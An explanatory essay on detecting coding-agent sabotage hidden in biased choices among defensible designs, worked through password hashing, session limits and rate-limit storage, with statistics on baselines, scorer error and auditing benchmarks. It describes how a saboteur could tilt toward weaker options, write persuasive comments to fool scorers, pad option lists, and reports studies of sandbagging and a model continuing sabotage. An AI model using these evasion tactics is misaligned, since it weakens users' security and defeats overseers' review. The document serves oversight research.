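# Detecting AI coding sabotage hidden in choices between equally defensible designs

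## The problem, and the argument for counting choices

A coding agent is a language model with tools to write, run and commit software largely on its own. Besides familiar forms of sabotage such as planting a bug or a backdoor, a malicious agent could exploit the many software decisions that have several acceptable answers, choosing the poorer answer more often than an honest agent would. The code would work and each change would pass review. To have grounds for suspicion, someone would have to count the agent's choices and know how often honest agents make the same ones.

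Suppose a company asks an agent to build a login service, the part of a web application that checks a user's password and keeps them signed in. The company doesn't specify any tools, and the agent has to decide how to store passwords, how long a login lasts, and where to keep the counts of login attempts used to limit password guessing.

### Three decisions in a login service

A well-built service stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a deliberately slow one-way function, so a thief who copies the database must run that function for every guess. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute, require a "suitable password hashing scheme", which allows more than one. Whited (2026), in *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage*, a draft for the body that sets internet standards, lists four methods that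 give suitable results when properly configured, and ranks them. Whited recommends Argon2 for all new systems and scrypt where Argon2 is unavailable. Outside one family of login protocols that builds it in, PBKDF2 is recommended only where a service must comply with FIPS-140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Bcrypt is for systems that already use it.

The case against PBKDF2 is that it needs hardly any memory for each guess, so attackers can build chips that try enormous numbers of guesses in parallel. According to the documentation of argon2-cffi, a Python library for Argon2, the effective defense is a function that also needs a lot of memory for each guess. Still, if an agent picks PBKDF2 at 600,000 iterations (Whited's minimum) and adds a comment about customers who may need FIPS compliance, most reviewers would approve the code.

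Session length works the same way. A service can set an overall timeout, which ends a login after a fixed period, and an inactivity timeout, which ends it after a period without activity. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* allows a login to last up to 30 days at the lowest level of assurance, with no inactivity limit required. One level up, the recommended maximums are 24 hours overall and one hour idle. According to NIST's *Session Management*, the right limits depend on factors such as the type of device and the nature of the application, so either choice is defensible for a low-stakes service. But the 30-day limit may give someone who steals an unlocked laptop up to a month of access.

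NIST caps consecutive failed attempts on an account at 100, so the service has to store a count of failures. The simplest place is the program's own memory. Flask-Limiter's *Configuration*, a manual page for a Python rate-limiting library, urges caution about doing this in production, because each process keeps its own counts and loses them when it stops. Quart-Rate-Limiter's *Changing the store* describes memory as that library's default and warns that running several copies of the application raises the overall limit. With four copies, a limit of ten attempts a minute can become as many as forty. Both libraries can instead keep the counts in Redis, a separate data store that all the copies share. The readme of Express Rate Limit, a similar package for JavaScript, calls the memory store "probably fine" for preventing abuse but unsuitable for several servers. Memory is a normal choice while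 the company runs a single server, but it can allow more attempts than intended once the company adds a second.

Each of these answers is a defensible design, meaning that a competent reviewer would accept it for the task even if they would have chosen another. All the defensible designs for one decision form its reasonable set. A weaker option is one that scores worse than another in the same set on a stated measure, which in this job is security. Biased selection means choosing the weaker option more often than an honest agent would on the same decisions.

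The agent's preference matters because the agent may be the only one who makes the decision. Amplifying, a group that studies what coding agents pick, points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't just suggest a tool but also installs the packages, configures the connections and commits the code. An explanatory comment doesn't reveal much either. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that all 16 of the caches the model built by hand came with a written note naming Redis as the replacement. An in-memory counter with the comment "move to Redis when we scale" therefore looks like routine work, and a saboteur could leave the same comment.

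### Bugs, backdoors, refusals and honest bad work

Most research on sabotage by AI systems has looked at conduct that is easier to recognise. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) treated code sabotage as the insertion of subtle bugs. It tested this with a game in which an attacking model tried to keep several consequential bugs in a codebase for a simulated two weeks while a defending model reviewed its work. The attacker won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are long out of date, but the direction of the result makes sense because a better reviewer finds more errors. Using PBKDF2 in a login service, however, is a defensible choice. A better reviewer may well remark that Argon2 would be stronger, but the agent can agree and change it, and the reviewer will have learned almost nothing about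 the agent.

A backdoor, a hidden way in for someone who knows about it, is even harder to explain away once a reviewer finds it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The report treats code backdoors and "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research as separate risk pathways. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. Biased selection overlaps with it, since an agent that knows Argon2 is better but writes PBKDF2 is doing less than it could. However, sandbagging commonly shows up as a poor score or a failed task, while with biased selection the agent finishes the task and the tests pass.

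Open refusal leaves a record that anyone can read. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, describes a model that refuses to do safety research as less dangerous than one whose research quietly supports the wrong conclusion. Auditors also do well against saboteurs that don't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to conceal it, and a human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. This result is only weak evidence that auditors would catch an agent that has a respectable reason for everything it does.

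The most closely related paper, *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, describes a benchmark of nine machine-learning projects with sabotaged variants. Some of the sabotages were "completely reasonable decisions" that made an experiment come out wrong, though these seemed to be rare. Auditors had more trouble locating flawed design choices than logic errors, and often the hard part was telling whether something suspicious was deliberate or an honest mistake. But those saboteurs had a harder task than the agent in the login example, because they had to reverse an experiment's key finding, and most changes to a single design decision were too small to do that. An agent that only wants to make the company's systems somewhat easier to break into doesn't need any single change to be decisive.

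Honest poor work can produce the same code as sabotage. *Password hashing* describes moving user accounts out of Keycloak, during which the developer kept Keycloak's default setting, PBKDF2 at 27,500 iterations, without thinking much about it. A manager noticed that this was below current recommendations, and the developer initially raised the figure to 600,000. An agent that kept the original setting on purpose would have produced an identical file.

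There is little evidence that current agents do any of this deliberately. Researchers at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found no unprompted sabotage in four Claude models, although all of them sometimes only partly completed their tasks. When AISI started the models partway through research that earlier actions had begun to undermine, one of them, Mythos Preview, continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, and in most of those its reasoning did not match its output. *When does Claude sabotage code* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 often sabotaged code in a contrived conflict of goals, but that in more realistic settings the quality of its code did not correlate with which companies it disliked. These results are evidence against gross misconduct, but checking each run for sabotage would probably miss a moderate tilt in how an agent chooses among acceptable designs.

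### Forty per cent against fifty-five

Suppose that over many decisions like the three above, honest agents take the weaker option 40% of the time because of library defaults, habit, or a wish to avoid running one more server. Suppose also that a suspect agent takes it 55% of the time. Both figures are hypothetical. The baseline rate is the rate at which honest agents choose the weaker option on the same kind of decision, here 40%. The suspect's excess rate is its own rate minus the baseline, here 15 percentage points.

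Now suppose the agent makes one choice and picks PBKDF2. An agent with this bias does so with probability 0.55 and an honest one with probability 0.40, so the choice is 0.55/0.40 = 1.375 times as probable if the agent is biased. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. If the agent had picked Argon2, the ratio would have been 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is slight evidence of honesty. For someone who initially believed that one agent in a hundred has this bias, seeing PBKDF2 should raise the probability that this agent has it from 1% to about 1.4%, which is still too low to reasonably act on.

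Likelihood ratios multiply, provided the decisions are independent of each other. If the agent makes 100 decisions and takes the weaker option in 55 of them, the combined ratio is

$$1.375^{55} \times 0.75^{45} \approx 96,$$

and the observer who started at one in a hundred is now at roughly even odds. If the agent had taken the weaker option 40 times, the same calculation would give about 1/92, strong evidence the other way. No individual decision got any more suspicious between the first and the hundredth. The small ratios piled up.

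In practice, an overseer would want a rule, fixed in advance, for when to raise an alarm. Suppose the rule is to flag any agent that takes the weaker option at least 49 times in 100. The probability of flagging an honest agent, called the false positive rate, is then about 4%. The probability of flagging an agent whose bias has a stated size is called the test's power, and it is about 90% for an agent that tends to take the weaker option 55% of the time. The power is much lower for a smaller bias, and the same rule catches an agent with a 45% rate only about one time in four. Lowering the threshold to 45 would raise the power against the 55% agent to about 98%, but it would also flag about 18% of honest agents.

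### Five premises

That arithmetic holds only if somebody can sort the choices into weaker and stronger, 40% is the right baseline, and the hundred decisions are separate and alike. The full argument for detecting sabotage by counting choices has five premises, and each can fail in a different way.

1. **Reviewers can list the reasonable options and rank them.** Without a ranking there is nothing to count. If the login service really must comply with FIPS-140, PBKDF2 may be the right answer, and a tally that marks it as weaker will accuse the agent of following the rules. The edge of the set is uncertain as well. Whited accepts PBKDF2 for some services, while the argon2-cffi documentation calls it unfit for hashing passwords at all. On that stricter view the agent has made a plain mistake, and a reviewer could object to it without any statistics.

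2. **One choice carries little evidence.** This is the premise that makes counting necessary. If it were false, because saboteurs favoured designs that honest agents almost never pick, then per-sample review (judging one code change at a time on its own merits) would do the job and nobody would need a baseline. There is an opposite failure too. If biased and honest agents chose the weaker option equally often, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, and a thousand choices would prove no more than one.

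3. **Someone can measure the honest rate.** Suppose the true baseline for these decisions is 50% and the overseer believes it is 40%. The rule that was meant to flag 4% of honest agents now flags about 62% of them. The natural remedy is to give the same tasks to comparison agents, other models or developers whose choices serve to estimate the baseline, but if those agents share the suspect's bias, the excess shrinks or disappears. Collecting the choices is at least feasible. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, put 2,430 open-ended requests to Claude Code across 20 categories of tool, named no tool in any of them, and could extract a choice in 85.3% of cases. What they measured is what a model picks, which is a baseline only on the further assumption that the model is honest.

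4. **The agent makes enough comparable choices to test.** With 20 decisions instead of 100, a rule that keeps the false positive rate under 5% has to wait for 13 weaker choices, and it then catches the 55% agent only about a quarter of the time. Adding dissimilar decisions to make up the number is risky, because preferences move with the setting: Amplifying found that in 13 of 20 categories the most frequent pick changed when the project's existing technology changed. Nor do repeated copies help. If forty services import one password module, the agent made one decision about hashing, and counting it forty times would manufacture evidence.

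5. **Investigators can rule out innocent causes of an excess.** An agent may truly choose weaker designs more often than its peers because it learned from older code, or because somebody's instructions told it to keep things simple. Google DeepMind's researchers ran into a version of this with *Gram* (2026), a framework for auditing agents for sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulated runs, and many of those cases came down to overeagerness, in the form of excessive role-playing and goal-seeking. If this premise fails while the others hold, the count still shows that the agent's code is weaker than it needs to be, which is reason enough to change the agent's instructions or replace it. It does not show that the agent meant any harm.

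## Which designs count as reasonable, and which of them is weaker

Someone has to decide which designs are reasonable, and which of those are weaker, before counting an agent's choices. If too few designs are accepted as reasonable, ordinary engineering choices will be treated as evidence of sabotage, but if too many are, a saboteur can choose poor designs without any reviewer objecting.

### Standards, experts and samples

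Published guidance can help show which designs count as reasonable, and password hashing has more of it than most decisions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security advice, ranks Argon2id, a variant of Argon2, first, according to the reference page *Argon2id*. *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing* (2026) says OWASP treats its five listed Argon2id settings as equally strong, since each trades processor time for memory. Two of them are 19 MiB of memory with two passes and 46 MiB with one, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *Argon2id, bcrypt, and scrypt*. Where Argon2id is unavailable, OWASP recommends scrypt with a cost parameter of at least $2^{17}$, as WorkOS reports. Bcrypt needs a work factor of at least 10 and ideally 12, and PBKDF2 with SHA-256 needs 600,000 iterations.

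A reviewer who relies on this advice therefore has at least eight reasonable options, some of which allow a range of settings. Each step in bcrypt's work factor doubles the work, so an attacker must do four times as much work per guess against a service at 12 as against one at 10, and the advice allows both.

Lists like this go out of date. *Align default values to OWASP recommended* (firaja, 2022), written for a password library in October 2022, lists OWASP's minimums at the time as 15 MiB for Argon2id and 310,000 iterations for PBKDF2. An older copy of OWASP's *Password Storage Cheat Sheet* has bcrypt as the default choice. A line of code with 310,000 iterations was inside the set in 2022 and is outside it now, even if the code hasn't changed. Formal standards change more slowly; NIST's *SP 800-63B-4* (2025) replaced a guideline from 2017. Anyone who draws the set from a list should at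 least record which edition they used.

A standard's wording can also leave room for argument about which designs are reasonable. *Password Storage* (2026), an IETF draft by Whited, prohibits plain text, reversible encryption, obsolete functions such as MD5, and functions built for speed, such as SHA-256, used on their own. But it only recommends a distinct salt for each user. A salt is a random value that the service mixes into the password before hashing. If all users share one, an attacker can test each guess against every account at once. In IETF documents, a good enough reason can override a recommendation, so an agent that used one salt for everybody could argue that it had broken no rule. Most reviewers would reject the code anyway, so their standard for a reasonable design is evidently stricter than the draft's wording.

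Few decisions have even this much guidance. There is no standard list of approved places to keep a cache, for example, so experts have to decide which options are reasonable. Experts can take a project's circumstances into account, but they sometimes disagree, as Whited and the argon2-cffi maintainers do over PBKDF2. People who have just seen one design are also not good at thinking of others. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 participants an AI agent's analyses of a data question. Participants who saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, relied on it more than participants who saw several. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested a specific alternative and mostly stayed with the decisions on the screen. They were not security engineers reviewing code, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, it seems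 wise to have experts write down the reasonable options before they see which one the agent picked.

The remaining approach is to give the same task to many agents or developers, have them work separately, and collect the results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, did this with a statistical problem, giving 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. When testing whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both measures are legitimate, and a reviewer who knew of only one would have learned about the other.

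However, the agents' analyses did not cover the full range of defensible designs. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares. None used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had used on a similar task, although Gao and Xiao think the wording of the instructions may explain part of this. Choices also differed by company, with 34 of 35 OpenAI agents counting shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The agents also have to be isolated from each other, because in trial runs without isolation some of them found and copied the others' work.

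A sample shows which designs are common among the models in it, not which are acceptable. Half the solutions could use an outdated library default, while a good design might not appear at all. I would first sample for candidates, then use standards to reject the clearly unacceptable ones, and leave the doubtful cases to experts.

### Listing every defensible path

Statisticians do this more systematically. An analyst testing whether a policy worked has to decide which observations to drop, how to define the outcome and what to control for. A choice with two or more defensible options is a fork, and a specification picks one option at every fork. Published papers usually report a handful of specifications, so readers can't tell whether the others would have given the same answer.

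Multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the defensible combinations of options and reports all the results. Specification-curve analysis, from Simonsohn and colleagues in 2020, plots the results as a curve from lowest to highest, above a grid that marks the options behind each point. A reader can see whether the published estimate falls in the middle of the curve or at one end. To be included, a specification has to be theoretically justified, statistically valid and different from the others.

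The same idea works for the login service. Four hashing methods, three session lengths and two places to keep the failure counts make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible builds. A reviewer could score all 24 for security and see where the agent's build ranks. Coming 23rd would be weak evidence of sabotage, because a random choice would land in the bottom two places one time in twelve, and honest agents don't choose at random, since library defaults lead them to favor particular builds. An overseer could get stronger evidence by comparing the agent's ranks on fifty services with those of honest agents on the same services.

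The obstacle has been labour. Gao and Xiao cite a finance study in which 343 researchers put in about 27 person-years to map the disagreement over six hypotheses. Their alternative, agentic multiverse analysis, gives the listing to AI agents. It takes eight agent sessions per paper, and no agent checks its own work:

1. A configuration agent records the paper's main claim, and a person reviews the record. A reproduction agent then recomputes the published estimate, and nothing else starts until the numbers match.
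2. A brainstorming agent reads the paper, the data and the code and lists the forks. Each option must point to a named variable or file.
3. A separate validation agent grades every option as valid, questionable or invalid. It selects the combinations to run, and it fixes the test of statistical significance before any estimate exists.
4. An implementation agent writes a script that runs every selected combination.
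5. A review agent checks the script against the list and the raw data, and sends it back if the results would be untrustworthy.
6. A commentary agent looks up what the paper's authors wrote about the forks that matter most, and a report agent assembles the findings from the scripts' output.

Gao and Xiao ran this on ten studies from a management journal, which cost $28 to $96 and took two to five hours of agent time per paper. The brainstorming agents listed 1,857 options. The validation agents rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624, about a third, questionable. In software, too, many designs will probably be neither clearly reasonable nor clearly unreasonable.

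The resulting 1,755 estimates supported some papers' conclusions much better than others'. In one paper, all 216 specifications agreed with the published direction, although only 30% were also statistically significant. In another, none of the 108 specifications supported the published conclusion, and 78% pointed in the opposite direction. In the eight papers where any specification supported the conclusion, the single most influential fork changed the share that did by 15 to 93 percentage points. The published texts mostly didn't mention the forks most able to overturn a result.

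In one paper, only the published one of several ways to construct the sample gave a result that crossed the usual threshold for significance, which comes close to the problem of biased selection. Gao and Xiao decline to infer intent from patterns like this, since researchers may have good reasons that they never wrote down. The same restraint is appropriate when a coding agent's build ranks last once.

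Which designs count as reasonable also depends on the model that lists them. When a second company's model repeated the exercise, the two models agreed on 221 of 334 matched options and reached the same overall verdict on six of ten papers. For one of the other four, the original run found that 10% of specifications supported the conclusion, while the repeat found 46% because the second model never proposed a control for an existing trend. In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, missing a design choice made the verdict more lenient.

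For code, this means the suspect agent shouldn't write the list of reasonable designs. It could leave out Argon2id, or pad the list with designs worse than the one it prefers, and its choice would look average either way. Another copy of the same model wouldn't be much better at writing it. Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models, which would also make this manipulation harder.

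### How much room a justified choice leaves

Cryptographers have worked out how much damage someone can do while making only choices they can justify. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on everybody using a suitable curve, an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$ with enormous coefficients. Usually a central authority picks the curve. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) asked what happens if that authority is malicious and secretly knows of a weakness in a small fraction of the curves that pass every public test. Their paper, known as BADA55, is written as mock advice to the saboteur, whom they call Jerry.

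The researchers had no secret weakness to plant, so they used a harmless marker instead. In most of their demonstrations, a coefficient had to contain the characters BADA55 when written in hexadecimal. If Jerry can produce an acceptable curve with a marker that appears by chance once in 131,000 curves, he can also produce one with a real weakness that is equally rare. The public's requirements for accepting a curve determine how rare a weakness he can aim for, and the researchers modelled five possible sets of requirements. The timings in the first two rows come from the first version of Bernstein and colleagues' paper.

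| What the public demands | Room left to Jerry | What the room allows |
|---|---|---|
| The curve passes the known security tests | As many curves as he can generate | A coefficient with an elaborate pattern, after 78 minutes on one processor core |
| A coefficient comes from hashing a published seed | As many seeds as he can try | A marker with odds of 1 in $2^{32}$, after 7 hours on 41 graphics cards |
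| The seed comes from a famous constant | About $2^{20}$ procedures tried | A marker with odds of about 1 in $2^{17}$, several times over |
| The curve is the first to meet stated rules | 294,912 combinations of rules | A weakness of about 1 in 100,000 |
| The curve is the fastest that meets the security rules | Fewer than 960 curves | A weakness of very roughly 1 in 1,000 |

The famous constants are the most instructive case, because they were supposed to solve the problem. Brainpool, a German consortium, distrusted unexplained seeds and took its own from the digits of $e$. Cryptographers call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", after the magician's gesture. But $e$ is not the only famous number. The BADA55 team began with 17 constants, including $\pi$, $\sqrt{2}$ and $\cos(1)$, and added their reciprocals. Someone also has to decide how to turn the digits into a seed, which hash function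 to use, and how to move on to the next candidate when a curve fails the tests. The first version of the paper multiplies the options out:

$$73 \times 10 \times 6 \times 2 \times 5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 8 = 1{,}401{,}600.$$

The factors are the numbers of possible starting values, hash functions, seed lengths, byte orders, counter lengths, counter positions, rounding methods and ways of deriving one coefficient from the other. None of these numbers is large, and most of the options would pass without comment.

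The team then wrote up one of the rigged procedures as a standards body might. They took the seed from $\cos(1)$ because Brainpool had already used $e$ and $\pi$, and an older hash function had used $\sin(1)$. They replaced a deprecated hash function with the newest one at its highest security level, and Brainpool's complicated search with a simple counter. The result looked like an improvement on Brainpool, and in some ways it was. Johannes Merkle, who co-wrote a Brainpool specification, objected that $\cos(1)$ was "quite arbitrarily chosen". BADA55 Crypto's *New VPR curves* (2015) describes the team's response, which was another curve containing the marker, this time with a seed from $e$.

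A short formula in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) shows why this works. If a weakness affects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of curves and Jerry can choose among $N$ of them, the chance that at least one of his options is weak is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx N\varepsilon,$$

where the approximation holds while $N\varepsilon$ is small and the curves are statistically independent. With about a million procedures and a one-in-a-million weakness, $N\varepsilon$ is about 1 and the exact expression gives 63%. That is the basis for the claim that Brainpool-style criteria leave room to target a one-in-a-million weakness. The published example was less extreme. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, pointed out on a mailing list that its marker had odds of roughly 1 in $2^{17}$.

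Bernstein and colleagues do not claim that anyone has sabotaged a real standard this way, but they report that people who see one procedure "find it extremely difficult to envision the entire space" of alternatives. This fits what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw with data analyses. People may also not check the justification they are given. The BADA55 team discovered that Brainpool's published procedure did not generate any of its standard curves below 512 bits, and found no mention of this in Brainpool's documents.

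In cryptography, a security parameter is a number, such as the length of a key, that sets how hard an attack will be. The looseness of the public's standard similarly affects how hard Jerry's attack will be. Changing the standard from "the first curve that meets the rules" to "the fastest curve" cuts his options by a factor of at least 300, and the change doesn't require knowing his secret weakness. Asking him for reasons restricts him much less, because he has reasons for each of his million procedures.

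While Jerry looks for one rare curve in a huge set, a coding agent picks options it already knows to be weaker from many small sets. Ten decisions with three acceptable answers each still allow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ different builds, and an overseer who judges each answer separately would approve any of them, including the worst.

Tightening the standard removes options that some honest developers need. For example, a service that must comply with FIPS-140 can't simply switch to Argon2id. Where nobody has such a need, a company can require one option. If its rules require Argon2id with 46 MiB of memory, any reviewer can spot PBKDF2 as a violation, and there is one fewer decision to analyse statistically.

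### Weaker on what measure, and where?

Ranking the reasonable designs by strength requires a measure, and a poorly chosen one can give the wrong order. *Minimum Password Settings* ranks hashing functions by how many guesses an attacker can make per second on a current graphics card, and aims to keep that number below 10,000. On this measure, PBKDF2 needs at least 210,000 iterations with SHA-512, 600,000 with SHA-256 and 1,300,000 with SHA-1. These settings are meant to give similar protection, but an overseer who compared only the iteration counts would rate the SHA-512 setting as much the weakest, and so mistake a preference for SHA-512 for a preference for weaker designs.

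Knowing which designs are equally secure matters for the same reason. If OWASP is right that its five Argon2id settings are equally strong, an agent that always picks the one with the least memory has shown no bias toward weaker security. The developer in *Password hashing* chose the 19 MiB setting because the company's rented servers were short of memory. It was also about ten times faster than PBKDF2 at 600,000 iterations, taking roughly 0.06 seconds per password against 0.7, so speed would have been a poor reason to choose PBKDF2 on those servers.

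The ranking can also reverse when the rest of the system changes. Suppose a service has to check whether a user may open a page. Querying the database each time is slow, so the service caches each answer for five minutes. If the service runs as a single process, its own memory is arguably a more secure place for the cache than Redis. When an administrator removes somebody's access, the process deletes the cached answer and the removal takes effect immediately. Redis would add a network service that someone has to lock down and keep patched, and an intruder who got into it might be able to grant themselves permissions.

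Now suppose the company runs four copies of the service. The copy that handles the removal deletes its own cached entry, but the other three may still have theirs. Until those expire, a dismissed employee could get through on up to three in four requests. A shared cache prevents this, so caching in each copy's memory is now the weaker option, even though the agent's code hasn't changed.

Whether a design counts as "weaker" therefore depends on the setting and on what the agent could have known when it chose. If the deployment files specified four copies of the service, an in-memory cache counts as weaker. If they specified one and the company expanded a year later, it doesn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues draw a related distinction between an output that is valid for the task as stated and one that is valid for this user, who may have needs the request didn't mention. When the setting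 is unclear, an overseer can leave the decision out of the count, or do the count under both labels and see whether the conclusion changes. The overseer has to settle on one of these rules before anyone looks at which agent chose what, because otherwise they could pick the rule that gives the verdict they want.

### Four ways to score a choice

An executable security test runs the finished code and attacks it. For login limits, a test could start four copies of the service, send a hundred wrong passwords and count how many the service accepts for checking. Reassuring comments in the code can't change that count. But somebody has to write a test for each kind of decision, and the test has to measure how much better one design does than another, because every design in the reasonable set ought to pass a simple pass-or-fail test.

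Static analysers are programs that check source code against a set of rules without running it. They are consistent, inexpensive to run, and good at separating reasonable designs from unreasonable ones. A rule can catch an unsalted MD5 hash, for instance. They are much less useful for telling which of two reasonable designs is weaker. PBKDF2 at 600,000 iterations may break no rule, and the source code may not show how many copies of a service will run, even when the choice between designs depends on it. An agent that knows the rules can also write code that only just satisfies them.

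Language-model judges can read the deployment files along with the code and review thousands of decisions, but their reliability is a problem. In Gao and Xiao's comparison of two companies' models, agreement on the options was 74% for estimation methods and 60% for what to measure and on whom. When they compared three models on four papers, the models agreed where textbooks have a settled answer and disagreed where several methods are defensible, which is where biased selection happens. A judge may also be persuaded by the agent's excuses, or share its preferences if both come from the same company.

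Experts can handle unusual settings that a test's author never thought of, but they are slow and expensive, especially for a hundred decisions. It is probably better to have two experts score a random sample without knowing which agent wrote the code. Where they agree, or where an executable test can settle the question, the labels can be used to measure how often a cheaper method is wrong.

### What scoring errors cost

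Two numbers describe those errors. Sensitivity is the probability that the scorer marks a choice as weaker when it really is. Specificity is the probability that the scorer marks a choice as not weaker when it really isn't. If an agent's true rate of weaker choices is $p$, the scorer will report a rate of

$$q = \text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p).$$

The first term is the weaker choices that the scorer catches, and the second is the sound choices that it marks down by mistake. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives

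$$q = (1-\text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times p.$$

When an overseer subtracts one agent's reported rate from another's, the constant at the front cancels:

$$q_1-q_0 = (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times(p_1-p_0).$$

If honest agents choose the weaker design 40% of the time and the suspect chooses it 55% of the time, a scorer with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would report rates of 44% and 53%. The measured difference would be 9 points instead of the true 15.

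The number of decisions that a test needs grows with the inverse square of the difference. Shrinking 15 to 9 therefore multiplies it by about $(15/9)^2 \approx 2.8$. With a known baseline, a 5% false positive rate and 90% power, the usual approximation gives about 93 decisions with perfect scoring and about 262 with this scorer. The cost rises quickly as accuracy falls:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Observed difference when the true one is 15 points | Decisions needed, relative to perfect scoring |
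|---|---|---|
| 95% each | 13.5 points | 1.2 times |
| 90% each | 12 points | 1.6 times |
| 80% each | 9 points | 2.8 times |
| 70% each | 6 points | about 6 times |
| 60% each | 3 points | about 25 times |

If sensitivity and specificity are both 50%, the scorer is guessing at random, and scoring more decisions won't help. An overseer who knows the two error rates can estimate the true difference by dividing the observed difference by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), but this doesn't recover the lost precision.

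The baseline also has to come from the same scorer. If experts measured the honest rate at 40% and the 80%-accurate scorer judged the suspect, an honest suspect would come out at 44% and appear to have an excess of 4 points.

All of this assumes that the scorer makes the same errors on every agent's code, and a clever saboteur would try to break that assumption. Suppose the suspect writes such convincing comments that the scorer's sensitivity on its code drops from 80% to 60%. Its reported rate falls to 42%, below the honest agents' 44%, so its bias no longer shows. An honest agent can also look biased. If its style is unfamiliar and the scorer's specificity on its code is 70%, its reported rate is 50%, which is 6 points above the other honest agents' even though it is no more biased than they are. Collecting more decisions won't fix either problem. Removing comments and names and putting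 all the code into a common format before scoring should help, as should measuring the error rates separately for each agent.

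## What review of a single change can and cannot show

One choice reveals little about an agent, even if the scorer never makes a mistake. In the running example, an unbiased agent makes the weaker choice 40% of the time and a biased agent 55%, so one weaker choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.375. Multiplying the prior odds of bias, here 1 to 99, by that ratio raises the probability of bias from 1% to only about 1.4%.

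### The most that one choice can prove

A more extreme saboteur would give itself away faster, but not by much. If honest agents choose the weaker option at rate $p_0$ and the biased agent at rate $p_1$, the likelihood ratio of one weaker choice is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}\le\frac{1}{p_0},$$

because $p_1$ is a probability and can't exceed 1. With a baseline rate of 40%, the ratio can't go above 2.5, even for an agent that takes the weaker option every time. Seeing PBKDF2 once would then raise a 1% suspicion to about 2.5%, and seeing Argon2 once would clear the suspect of that particular charge.

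The ratio can also be written as $1 + (p_1-p_0)/p_0$, which is one plus the excess rate divided by the baseline rate. A 15-point excess therefore hardly shows where honest agents usually choose the weaker option, and shows much more where they seldom do:

| Baseline rate | Ratio for a 15-point excess | Highest possible ratio | Most that a 1% suspicion can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.2% |
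| 40% | 1.375 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 10 | 9% |
| 5% | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 1% | 16 | 100 | 50% |

To raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to 50% based on a single choice, an observer needs a likelihood ratio of 99. Only a design that honest agents pick about 1% of the time or less can provide that. Some defensible designs may be that rare, but a reviewer would reject much of the code that honest agents almost never write, regardless of who wrote it. Where honest agents regularly choose the weaker option, as in the login service, no single choice can provide a ratio close to 99.

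The same ceiling applies to anything else a reviewer sees, with $p_0$ replaced by the rate at which honest agents produce that observation. This is a reason to check an agent's explanations as well as its code. Suppose the agent says it used PBKDF2 because some customers need FIPS compliance, but the company has no such customers. If honest agents invent a requirement like this in 2% of decisions and the biased agent does so in 10% (both figures are made up), the ratio is 5. That is stronger evidence than the choice of PBKDF2, but still far below 99, because honest agents also guess at what customers want.

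### Auditing a whole codebase

An auditor who can inspect a whole project has more evidence than one who sees a single change, particularly if the saboteur had to change the project's result. Auditing Sabotage Bench (2026), the nine-project benchmark from *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, tests this kind of audit. It pairs an honest version of each project with one or two sabotaged versions that have a different key finding. The auditor gets a paper and a codebase, which has a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and gives a probability of sabotage and a ranked list of five proposed fixes. The auditors were three language models and a group of humans. The humans had two hours each, could use language models, and started with the output of an audit by GPT-5.2.

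The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.77, and the human auditors reached 0.68. The top-1 fix rate, the share of sabotaged codebases for which the auditor's first proposed fix was the right one, was 42% for Gemini and 38% for the humans. Counting all five proposed fixes raised the rates to only 53% for Gemini and 54% for the humans.

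Converting an AUROC into a likelihood ratio requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of honest and sabotaged codebases follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 who flags 10% of honest codebases will flag about 41% of sabotaged ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 4, which raises a 1% probability of sabotage to about 4%. At the humans' AUROC of 0.68, the ratio would be about 2.7. Auditors would presumably do worse at detecting a tilt toward weaker password hashes, since that doesn't overturn any finding.

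The averages understate the gap between logic errors and flawed design choices. For logic errors (mistakes in the code or mathematics), Gemini's five proposals nearly always included the right fix. For four of the flawed design choices (unsuitable settings, prompts or training data), each auditor's five proposals included the right fix less than 20% of the time.

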